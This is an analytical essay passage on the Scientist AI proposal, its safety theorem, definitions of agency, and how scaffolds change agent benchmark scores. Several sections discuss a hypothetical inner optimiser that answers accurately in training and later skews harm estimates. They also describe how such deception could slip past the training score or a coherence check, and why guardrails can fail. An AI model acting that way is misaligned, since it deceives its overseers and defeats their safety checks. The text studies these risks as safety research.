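probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the Predictors are randomly initialised, before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band at the start, and training multiplies this share by at most 50, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 20,000.

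The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most C_bad times the share at the start, which is at most R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely training is to land in each band, so it can't exceed a limit that holds for every band.

The proof is short and contains little of the argument. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one grants the premise about C_bad. Formally, that premise requires only that C_bad be finite. A share can never exceed one, so if one in a million Predictors in a band is dangerous at the start, a C_bad of a million always satisfies the premise for that band. The bound is then 1, which rules out nothing. The bound is useful only if both the starting share and C_bad are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either in practice.

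The paper also gives a simpler argument as a fallback. With enough computation Q approaches P_n, so the deployed system will be safe in the limit if a guarded P_n would be. It is a further assumption that a guarded P_n would be safe over whole series of answers. The theorem adds to this argument because it concerns the imperfect Predictors that training passes through before it reaches the limit, which include any Predictor that anyone will actually use.

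### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Predictor that serves as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harmful event is severe damage to the mental health of a large number of users who were well at the start. Suppose this requires the Guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, and that in a given band one Predictor in a hundred makes any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that make all of them would be

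0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

The paper states that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the figure depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose instead that the errors have one cause. For example, some Predictors might misclassify a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign of recovery, and any Predictor that does so approves all 10,000 replies. The chance of any particular error is still one in a hundred, but so is the chance of all of them together. Even if only one Predictor in a million makes an error of this kind, the dangerous share is at least one in a million, which is far larger than 10^−20,000.

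Errors in a trained network often have common causes, since the same weights produce every answer. The most basic cause is ignorance. A Guardrail that answers 50 per cent to every question gives the same estimate for releasing a reply as for withholding it, so under the withholding rule above it approves every reply, for any α greater than zero. This Guardrail has no goals and passes the test of consequence invariance, but it is dangerous if the chatbot behind it is harmful.

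A developer would notice such a useless Guardrail from its poor training score. But R_shell is the largest share in any band, including bands full of Predictors that no one would deploy, so those bands can make the simple bound fail. The paper's appendix has a finer version that treats each band separately, so a developer could consider only the bands with good scores.

The appendix also replaces the independence estimate with a geometric one. It treats a Predictor's total error as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, of which only *m* matter for the harm. If all directions are equally likely, the harmful dimensions account on average for a fraction *m*/*d* of the arrow's squared length. With *d* = 1,000 and *m* = 10, that average is 1 per cent. If the harm needs 10 per cent, the paper's formula puts the share of dangerous arrows below exp(−500 × 0.144), or about 4 in 10^32. Real Predictors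 have far more dimensions, which would make the share smaller still.

Real networks, however, don't spread their errors evenly. Some errors barely affect the training score, so training does little to limit them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if the errors that matter for harm are of this kind. In the example, harmful errors might then make up 10 per cent of a typical arrow, and dangerous Predictors would be common. To make this less likely, they require training to give meaningful weight to questions about harm, so that mistakes on these questions affect the score.

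### Why training might not find them anyway

Even if dangerous Predictors are extremely rare, training might be good at finding them. Bengio (2025) made a similar estimate for the board game Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that gave an earlier version of the argument. If only one move in a hundred is good at each turn and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play has a chance of 0.01^100, or 10^−200, of finding a winning strategy. Yet programs trained by reward play Go better than any human, because training uses each win to steer the program toward better play.

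This is why C_bad matters more than R_shell, and why the theorem needs consequence invariance. Unlike training to play Go, which rewards winning, the Predictor's training never rewards a Predictor for bringing about H or any other outcome. Training can therefore move towards the dangerous Predictors only by accident, because they happen to share some feature that it does reward.

Critics have attacked other counting arguments, though not this one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in a passage that appears in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), try to debunk a counting argument for the opposite conclusion, that advanced AIs are likely to become schemers. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about computers to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because almost no possible protein works. This comparison applies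 less to Bengio and colleagues' argument than the Go example suggests, because their theorem has a separate factor for what the search process does. They have no estimate of that factor, but they expect it to depend on the specific harm and not on the enormous number of possible Predictors, and they propose ways to look for evidence against this.

### Inner optimisers

The accident that researchers have worried about most is training that produces an inner optimiser. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), asked when a trained model would itself be an optimiser, with an objective that may differ from the one its developers trained it on. A Predictor must forecast what generals, companies and chess players will do, and a network that can plan will forecast planners better. Researchers worry that some of this planning machinery might come to serve a goal of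 its own, so that the network gives accurate answers throughout training and later skews its estimates of harm.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the cause of the errors doesn't matter. At the exact minimum of the training score, Q equals P_n, so there are no errors for an inner optimiser to exploit. Short of the minimum, an inner optimiser would have to maintain a coordinated pattern of false answers about harm. Each false answer lowers its accuracy, no reward makes up for the loss, and Predictors with such a pattern are rare in every band. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

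The first part of this reply is strong. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for a lie that works, but nothing in the Predictor's training does so. The appeal to rarity is weaker, because a single inner optimiser could cause thousands of matching errors at once. It wouldn't need a memory to coordinate them, since the same weights process every query and can follow the same policy each time.

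The errors also need not lower the training score much. Suppose that questions about harm make up a tenth of the training weight and that the Predictor gives false answers to one in 100,000 of them. These answers carry a millionth of the total weight, so correcting them would barely improve the score. Planning ability also improves prediction, so training rewards it, and the accident may become more likely as Predictors become more capable. Bengio and colleagues allow for enrichment through features like capability, but they can't yet say how large it would be.

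### Knowledge that the Predictor doesn't report

A related objection comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. A model may represent a fact internally but instead give the answer a human would expect, so training it to give honest-looking answers doesn't guarantee that they reflect what it has learned.

The labelling is part of the reply, since a question in the factual form isn't about what a human would say. The reply also relies on the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language for difficult questions. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the final answer is an average over them. To produce a false "this is safe", the Predictor would have to give false probabilities to some of these statements. Those probabilities should conflict with its answers to related questions,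 and the training score penalises such conflicts.

Bengio claims only a partial solution. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and argues that with enough data and computation its confident answers will be right. It may still answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but he thinks this is enough for safety because a cautious operator can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act. Since future harm is rarely certain either way, he instead poses a question that has a definite answer, such as whether the posterior probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95.

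When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that the meaning of the latent statements might drift. Inside the model, the sentence "this reply is harmless" might come to mean something slightly different from what it means to us. He had arguments that this shouldn't happen, but couldn't completely rule it out. The 2026 paper also allows for beliefs that the model never puts into words, and for an inner optimiser that gives coherent explanations and steers only the answers that matter for safety. For that case Bengio and colleagues rely on the theorem, which depends on the same two numbers that no one has measured.

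### Criticism from outside

Most of the detailed outside criticism predates the theorem. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, argues, among other objections, that training on human text brings back the problem of a model that can play a malicious character. LawZero's answer is contextualization, which would resolve most of this objection if it works as described.

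Another argument is that nobody can learn what causes what from passive data alone. Ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but no amount of this data can show whether banning ice cream would prevent drownings. To find out, one has to intervene or assume something about the causes. The post's author thinks a system that never acts will always lag behind systems that explore. A commenter answered that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The author replied that this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

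The objection seems too strong as a claim about what a Predictor could learn, because its dataset can include the results of randomised trials, in which other people intervened, and the 2026 design also trains it on questions about interventions. The objection is more convincing as a claim about how quickly it could learn. A Predictor can't help choose the next experiment unless people or a scaffold prompt it to, and the more people automate this step, the more the whole system resembles an agent.

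The post also warns that a Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might describe steps that include building an agent. A Predictor with no goals could give the same answer if building an agent really were a good way to cure cancer. The objection is therefore about how people might use the answers, not about whether training can make the weights non-agentic.

Someone in Bengio's audience raised the possibility that an attacker who knows how the labelling works could try to get falsehoods into the data as facts. Bengio answered that developers should reserve the factual label for statements they know to be true, and must secure the pipeline that collects the data. The 2026 paper also treats attacks on the labelling system as an open risk.

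### What anyone has tested

There is very little direct evidence so far. In late November 2026, the publications on LawZero's *Research* page included one experimental paper, which found that existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when researchers disturb their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. The paper was not about a trained Predictor. MATS's *LawZero* page advertises research placements on contextualization and uncertainty estimation, so both are evidently still in development. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build the Predictor from a pretrained language model, but they suggest that retraining one with their objective and data could provide early evidence about the approach.

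In the most relevant outside experiment, *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent ordinary models give probabilities that fit together, a property that the Predictor's training is supposed to produce. Suppose a model, given a news source's record, puts the probability that the source is careful at 0.6. It also puts the probability that the source's latest report is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it isn't. The model should then give the report an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to match another.

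The two best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed their own implied answers by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with greater consistency. In every model, less consistent answers tended to be less accurate, which somewhat supports LawZero's hope that penalising inconsistency will improve accuracy.

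None of these models had Scientist AI training, so the experiment shows that a model can give coherent probabilities without it. Coherence is therefore poor evidence that a model has no goals. It is also a limited check on honesty. Suppose the record supported a 0.6 chance that a source was careful. A model that put that chance at 0.1 and the chance of a true report at 0.54 would still pass Potash's test perfectly, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. Somebody would have to compare the model's answers with the source's actual record to catch it.

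## The view that agency depends on where the boundary is drawn

The dispute so far has been about whether the weights or the system around them has the goals. Both sides assume that once we pick an object, there is a fact about whether it is an agent. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt this and think the question has no answer until somebody also specifies what counts as the object's actions, which outcomes matter and what may change around it.

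### Dennett's intentional stance

The view owes most to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to predict what a thing does. In the physical stance, we reason from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we expect it to do what its maker built it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent that chooses actions based on its beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

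*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but then we would have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance gives a much simpler description of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, because "it wants to win" is very short and a physical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. That network consists of weights and plays well without any search program around it, so Dennett's approach doesn't automatically support the view that only systems are agents.

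Philosophers disagree about how much the stance's usefulness shows about a thing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), taking the stance assumes nothing about the thing's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that the stance's usefulness is at least good evidence that the thing really is an agent.

The stance is also hard to apply to a chat assistant. We can work out what a dog believes from what it does, because we know roughly what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and that talking and acting are hardly distinct in pure conversation. A software agent is easier to interpret, because its actions can contradict its words.

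### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs *x* and outputs *y* and compares two hypotheses, which start out equally likely. If the system is a device, some rule maps its inputs to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and mostly picks the best action for reaching it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | *x*, *y*) = M_g(*y* | *x*) / (M_g(*y* | *x*) + M_d(*y* | *x*)).

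M_g is the probability of the recorded outputs averaged over a list of possible goals, and M_d is their probability averaged over possible rules. In the most general version, a rule whose description takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler rules count for more.

Their test case was a triangle moving around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device would react only to its last move and to what is in front of it, while an agent would head for one of the balloons. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps straight ahead over open floor, towards a red balloon that it hasn't yet reached. In the simplest version of the formulas, M_g is about 1/44 and M_d is 1/286, which gives an 87 per cent probability that the triangle is an agent. If all four balloons were directly behind it, that probability would be less than 1 in 2,000 after the same ten steps. Even if the triangle were heading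 for a door, an observer who hadn't listed the door as a possible goal would conclude that it was a device.

### Acting differently if actions had different effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe would therefore look like an excellent agent for stopping the water. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

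The main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side. The mouse chooses a side and ends up there with probability 0.75. Otherwise, it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 chance of getting it. If somebody changes the 0.9 to 0.1, choosing right gives only a 0.30 chance, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

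To make this formal, Kenton and colleagues give each variable V in a causal model a mechanism Ṽ, the rule by which V depends on its causes. For the mouse, D̃ is its decision rule and Ũ is the rule that settles whether it gets the cheese. D is a decision made for the sake of U if

- changing Ũ changes D̃, even when U has no further effects; and
- changing Ũ no longer changes D̃ once D has no effect on anything.

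The second condition separates steering from forecasting. A weather model that its owners regularly retrain would make different forecasts if the climate changed. But its forecasts would change even if nobody acted on them, so it doesn't forecast rain in order to bring anything about.

The test's result depends heavily on when the adapting happens. Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a cooler. The old thermostat works as before and makes a cold room colder, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together form an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, which no longer changes after training. They add that the relevant object for detecting goal-directed behaviour often includes the process that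 created the system.

Without that addition, the test would classify almost any set of weights as a non-agent, including those of the chess network trained to win. Language models are harder still to classify. Kenton and colleagues call people agents partly because they can be told that their actions now have different effects, but a language model can be told this too. If a program adds to the prompt that the left-hand switch now closes the gate, the same weights may produce a different choice. It's unclear why responding to new information should count as adaptation in a person but not in a model, even though the model's weights are a fixed function and only the input has changed.

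The test also gives a mixed result for Scientist AI. Under the consequence invariance that Bengio and colleagues require, training does not respond to what the Predictor's answers bring about, so the Predictor is not an agent with respect to events in the world, even if we include its training. But Kenton and colleagues classify a "critic", a component that learns to predict how much reward an action will earn, as an agent whose utility is the accuracy of its predictions. By the same reasoning, the Predictor together with its training is an agent that pursues a good training score. This needn't worry LawZero much, since it mainly wants to avoid a Predictor that steers the world, but "has no goals" is too broad a description of what its training is meant to produce.

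### Measuring goal-directedness

Two of Kenton's co-authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, later helped to write a criticism of the test. One can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse with mechanism variables or without them, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. It also answers only yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

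MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the system's behaviour, Pa_D is the information available to it when it makes decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. π′ ranges over the most random behaviours that achieve each level of success at goal U. The score is how much better we can predict the system by assuming it pursues U, with whatever degree of skill fits best, than by guessing at random.

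If a mouse with two options goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best such prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always goes away from it, because MEG does not distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it. A system that cannot affect an outcome scores zero for it.

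The result depends on which outcomes one measures. Given a rich enough list of goals, any deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since one of those goals will be to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. In a small simulated world with a cliff, they enlarged the goal area from one square to four along each of two edges. The behaviour was optimal every time, but its score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9.

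### Reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that each of these properties requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

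They illustrate the boundary with the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person feeling her way with a stick, which can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables we include, as Kenton and colleagues accept for their own test. Goals are even easier to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. We need some principle to exclude such cases, and one candidate is Dennett's criterion that attributing the goal must be useful. Finally, a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself must change.

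They give no formula and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work, but one can write their claim as

Agent(S; F) = Source(S; C) ∧ Goal(S; G) ∧ Adapts(S; A), where F = (B, C, G, A).

S is whatever lies inside the boundary B, C is the choice of causal variables, G is the principle that determines which goals count, and A is the set of changes that count as adapting. The left-hand side is undefined unless F is specified.

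### Four objects at the dam

The honest predictor at the dam gives us four objects to compare. One is its weights alone, with nobody using the answers. Another is a question box, where an engineer reads the forecast and works the gates herself. The loop is a program that asks the predictor about each gate setting, moves the gates and repeats this every hour. The last object is that loop together with the operator who chose its goal and can change it. Applying the definitions to the goal of keeping the water at a safe level gives these verdicts:

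| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Abel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bare weights** | Device | Not an agent | Zero | Not an agent if only changes to the weights count as adapting |
| **Question box** | May look like an agent if the engineer relies on it | Not an agent | Up to the maximum if the engineer relies on it | Depends on whether answering counts as acting |
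| **Loop with gates** | Agent, given a long enough record | Agent, if it learns when the gates' effects change | High | Agent if a change of gate setting counts as adapting |
| **Loop with operator** | Agent that may occasionally switch goals | Agent | High while the goal stays the same | Agent, though the boundary settles whose goal it is |

The accounts differ most on the question box. Suppose storms and calm weather are equally common, the box always forecasts correctly, and the engineer opens the gates whenever it forecasts a storm. The water level is safe if the gates are open in a storm and closed in calm weather, so it is always safe. The box therefore gets a MEG of 0.69, the same as the mouse that always finds its cheese, although the box has no preference about the level.

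Now suppose the engineer misreads the display and does the opposite. The honest box's forecasts are still accurate, but the level is always wrong. Its MEG is still 0.69, or −0.69 in a signed version that MacDermott and colleagues mention, so it now looks like a box that wants the wrong level. A box that wanted a safe level, and knew of the engineer's mistake, would forecast calm weather in a storm. To tell the honest box from one with a goal, we must change the effects of the forecasts and see whether the forecasts change, as Kenton's test requires. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score may need such interventions to separate true goals from spurious ones.

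The loop raises a different problem, which is that several parts may act as one agent. When a person and a robot share a goal, Kenton's algorithm merges them into a single agent, which its designers consider a mistake. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a criterion for when merging is right. A group counts as one agent if a simpler model that treats it as a single decision-maker correctly predicts what happens both with and without interventions.

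They prove that a common design in reinforcement learning meets this criterion. The critic only predicts reward and an "actor" only picks the action the critic rates highest, yet the pair behaves as one agent that maximises reward. The predictor and the line of code at the dam work together in much the same way. The proof therefore supports the premise needed for the argument about systems, that a whole can have a goal none of its parts has.

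### Whether frames make safety claims empty

If agency depends on where the boundary is drawn, a company can choose the boundary that suits it. A firm whose software trades shares all day could draw it around the weights and advertise the product as non-agentic, while a critic could draw it more widely and call the same product an agent. If neither is wrong, nobody can rely on the label for protection.

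Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) provide the theoretical basis for this worry in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that measures of goal-directedness reveal only how a system relates to the framework used to model it. Suppose a black hole replaces a mouse's cheese, so that the mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes. Random wandering then looks the same as pursuing the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. Even an ordinary mouse's goal is unclear, since its behaviour may fit wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese or just a full stomach.

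Looking inside the system may not settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in weights. That conclusion seems too strong for one experiment with toy networks, and a method that examines a network's activity while it runs might succeed where examining the raw weights fails.

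The reply to the worry is that a claim can be relative to a frame and still be true or false. A seated train passenger is at rest relative to her seat and moving fast relative to the track. Both are facts, and the second matters for the safety of anyone standing on the track. *Wigner's Frame* (2025) makes a similar point about an interpretation of quantum physics in which states are relative to reference frames but not subjective. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which proposes another definition of agents, adds that such claims allow comparisons as long as the same choices are used for both things compared.

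A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues shows that a claim of this kind can fail. They divided 1,000 citizens among five countries that vote on how much to pollute, and asked whether each country could be treated as a single agent. They changed the citizens' preferences and compared the predictions of a model that treats each country as an agent with a baseline that assumed no change in pollution. With the frame unchanged, the model's error was 95 and 89 per cent lower than the baseline's under two voting rules, but 9 per cent higher when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

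They also address trivial goals, such as a rock's goal of being a rock. Anything counts as an agent if every outcome satisfies its goal equally, but such a goal doesn't help predict behavior. Under their definition, a non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. They then prove that if none of the parts' rules responds to changes in the other mechanisms, the whole isn't a non-trivial agent, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the decision depends. So a claim about agency that is relative to a frame can still offer some reassurance about a combination of parts.

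Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, so long as researchers state their assumptions prominently. Others still hope to avoid frames. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) looks for agency in laws specific to the agent itself. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent must transform its inputs irreversibly, in a way that can itself change over time. Frozen weights would seem to fail this condition, while a loop with a memory might meet it, so anyone applying it would still have to specify whether they meant the weights or the loop.

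The reply works better for some parts of a frame than for others. Anyone can check a claim about a stated boundary and a stated outcome. But Abel and colleagues call the choice of which goals count arbitrary, and a developer free to make that choice could make "non-agentic" true by definition. For safety, at least, the choice shouldn't be arbitrary. A useful frame includes the outcomes people fear and every part through which the system could bring them about. The share-trading firm's claim about its weights may well be true, but it doesn't address its customers' worry about the trades.

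### Naming the boundary

On this view, anyone who calls an AI non-agentic has to specify which object they mean, which outcomes they think it doesn't pursue, and whether its training is part of the object. A claim about converting the model into an agent requires two boundaries, one around the existing model and one around what somebody might build from it, and a description of who would build it.

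*AI Safety* (2026) states that in Scientist AI, "Agency resides in an external scaffold", which receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions such as installing a software patch. The claim of non-agency therefore covers the Predictor but not a product that includes the scaffold. It would also help to know which outcomes the claim covers.

In the dam example, a developer might claim that the Predictor's weights, once trained, don't skew forecasts to change the water level, no matter who reads the forecasts or how they use them. An engineer could test this by telling the Predictor that she will open the gates only when it forecasts calm weather, then checking whether its storm forecasts change. If they don't, the town still needs a separate claim about the program that operates the gates.

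## What changes when the weights stay the same and the scaffold changes

In the dam example, one line of code turned an honest predictor into part of an agent. This shows what a scaffold can do in principle, but not how much difference scaffolds make to the models people use. Several experiments address this by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing the software around it.

### Two setups for ARC-AGI-3

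In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI agents explore, plan and learn. ARC Prize, which runs the test, lists the score in its *Results* table. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model got this score with a scaffold adapted to its provider, and that it scored 70.3 per cent with the standard scaffold ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies.

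ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it the rules, which squares form an object, or what counts as winning, so it has to experiment. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48 per cent on the published games.

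The two scaffolds differ in what they carry from one move to the next. The weights store nothing between moves, so the model can use an earlier discovery only if the scaffold puts it back into the input. The standard scaffold keeps any notes the model writes for itself. The adapted scaffold also keeps the model's reasoning from before earlier moves, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which means summarising the older parts of a long conversation so that they still fit in the input.

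The most detailed comparison is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores on non-public games at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
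| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

With the adapted scaffold and reasoning effort set to none, the model did better than it did with the standard scaffold at maximum effort, and it cost less (about $23,500 against $26,100). Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points with the standard scaffold but less than one point with the adapted scaffold, where there was hardly any room left for improvement. The scaffold's contribution therefore depended on the effort level, ranging from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. ARC Prize changed both memory features together, so we can't tell from its figures which mattered more.

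The two setups differed only in the model's memory, which LawZero's account of agency counts as part of intelligence, one of the three pillars. The model had the same actions available in both, and neither scaffold told it what to aim for. Memory also matters for goals, because the model has to remember a fifty-move plan between moves.

ARC Prize published some of the notes in which Astra kept its plans, written in a shorthand that the model made up as it played. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. This plan was in a text file, not in the weights. If the scaffold had deleted the file, the same weights would have had to work out the game again from the current grid. They might well have arrived at the same goal, since neither scaffold had supplied it. The scaffold stored the plan, but the ability to form one,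 and perhaps the tendency to, came from training.

The 99.9 per cent score depended on both the model and the harness (another word for scaffold), so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The gap between the two scores did come from the harness, but very similar memory settings had raised OpenAI's previous model only to 38.3 per cent on the public games.

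### One model with three scaffolds

Researchers have run that previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games with three different scaffolds. It scored 13.3 per cent with the official one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The model could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages.

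OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings it uses in its own products. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. It spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to start over.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) went much further with a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plan moves by running the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent with Schema.

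Part of that last gain may come from the researchers rerunning any game that scored below 80, at a higher reasoning effort, and keeping the better result. Suppose a game is equally likely to score 50 or 90 on any run. A single run averages 70, but this procedure raises the average to 80 even if the extra effort does nothing. A 10-point advantage would still leave the scaffold to explain most of the gap between 38 and 95.

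OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher of its two figures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explained the lower one in reply, saying that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since decided to publish both kinds of score. The standard scaffold is meant to compare models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one is meant to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it.

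Both scores measure the model together with a scaffold. Someone has to choose that scaffold before the model can be tested, even if they choose a minimal one. This is a practical case of the earlier point about reference frames. It was reasonable to conclude from the official run that GPT-5.6 Sol can't play these games, but the same weights could play them with a different scaffold.

The line between model and scaffold can also shift during a run. ARC Prize tried Astra with another scaffold, PRO-LONG, that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what it saw. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems right, although the model wrote most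 of the tools itself during the run.

### How far rankings survive a change of scaffold

ARC-AGI-3 is only one test, and it is unusual because a player that forgets what it has learned will almost certainly fail. Finding out whether scaffolds matter as much elsewhere requires testing many models with many scaffolds on many kinds of task.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) compared scaffolds as well as models, testing 9 models on 9 benchmarks that covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They all used one standard evaluation program, partly because bugs in such programs can look like failures of the model. Surprisingly, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons. Similarly, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort when it used the standard scaffold.

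*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines what can be learned from such rankings, using data from this leaderboard and another collection, Harbor Index. For each of 22 benchmarks, it estimates a reliability between 0 and 1, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things ranked. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models.

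A simplified formula shows why the two can differ so much. The reliability of a ranking of models is roughly

V_model / (V_model + V_fit/*s* + V_task/*t*).

A test with *s* scaffolds and *t* tasks has a reliability of V_model/(V_model + V_fit/*s* + V_task/*t*). V_model is how much the models differ on average across scaffolds, V_fit is how much scores depend on which model is paired with which scaffold, and V_task is how much they depend on which model gets which task. Suppose V_model is 4, V_fit is 6 and V_task is 100. With one scaffold and 100 tasks, the reliability is 4/(4 + 6 + 1), or 0.36. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.40, because the uncertainty about scaffolds would remain. Using six scaffolds with 100 tasks would raise it to 0.67.

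The real benchmarks show the same pattern. On those where the main problem was too few scaffolds, adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097.

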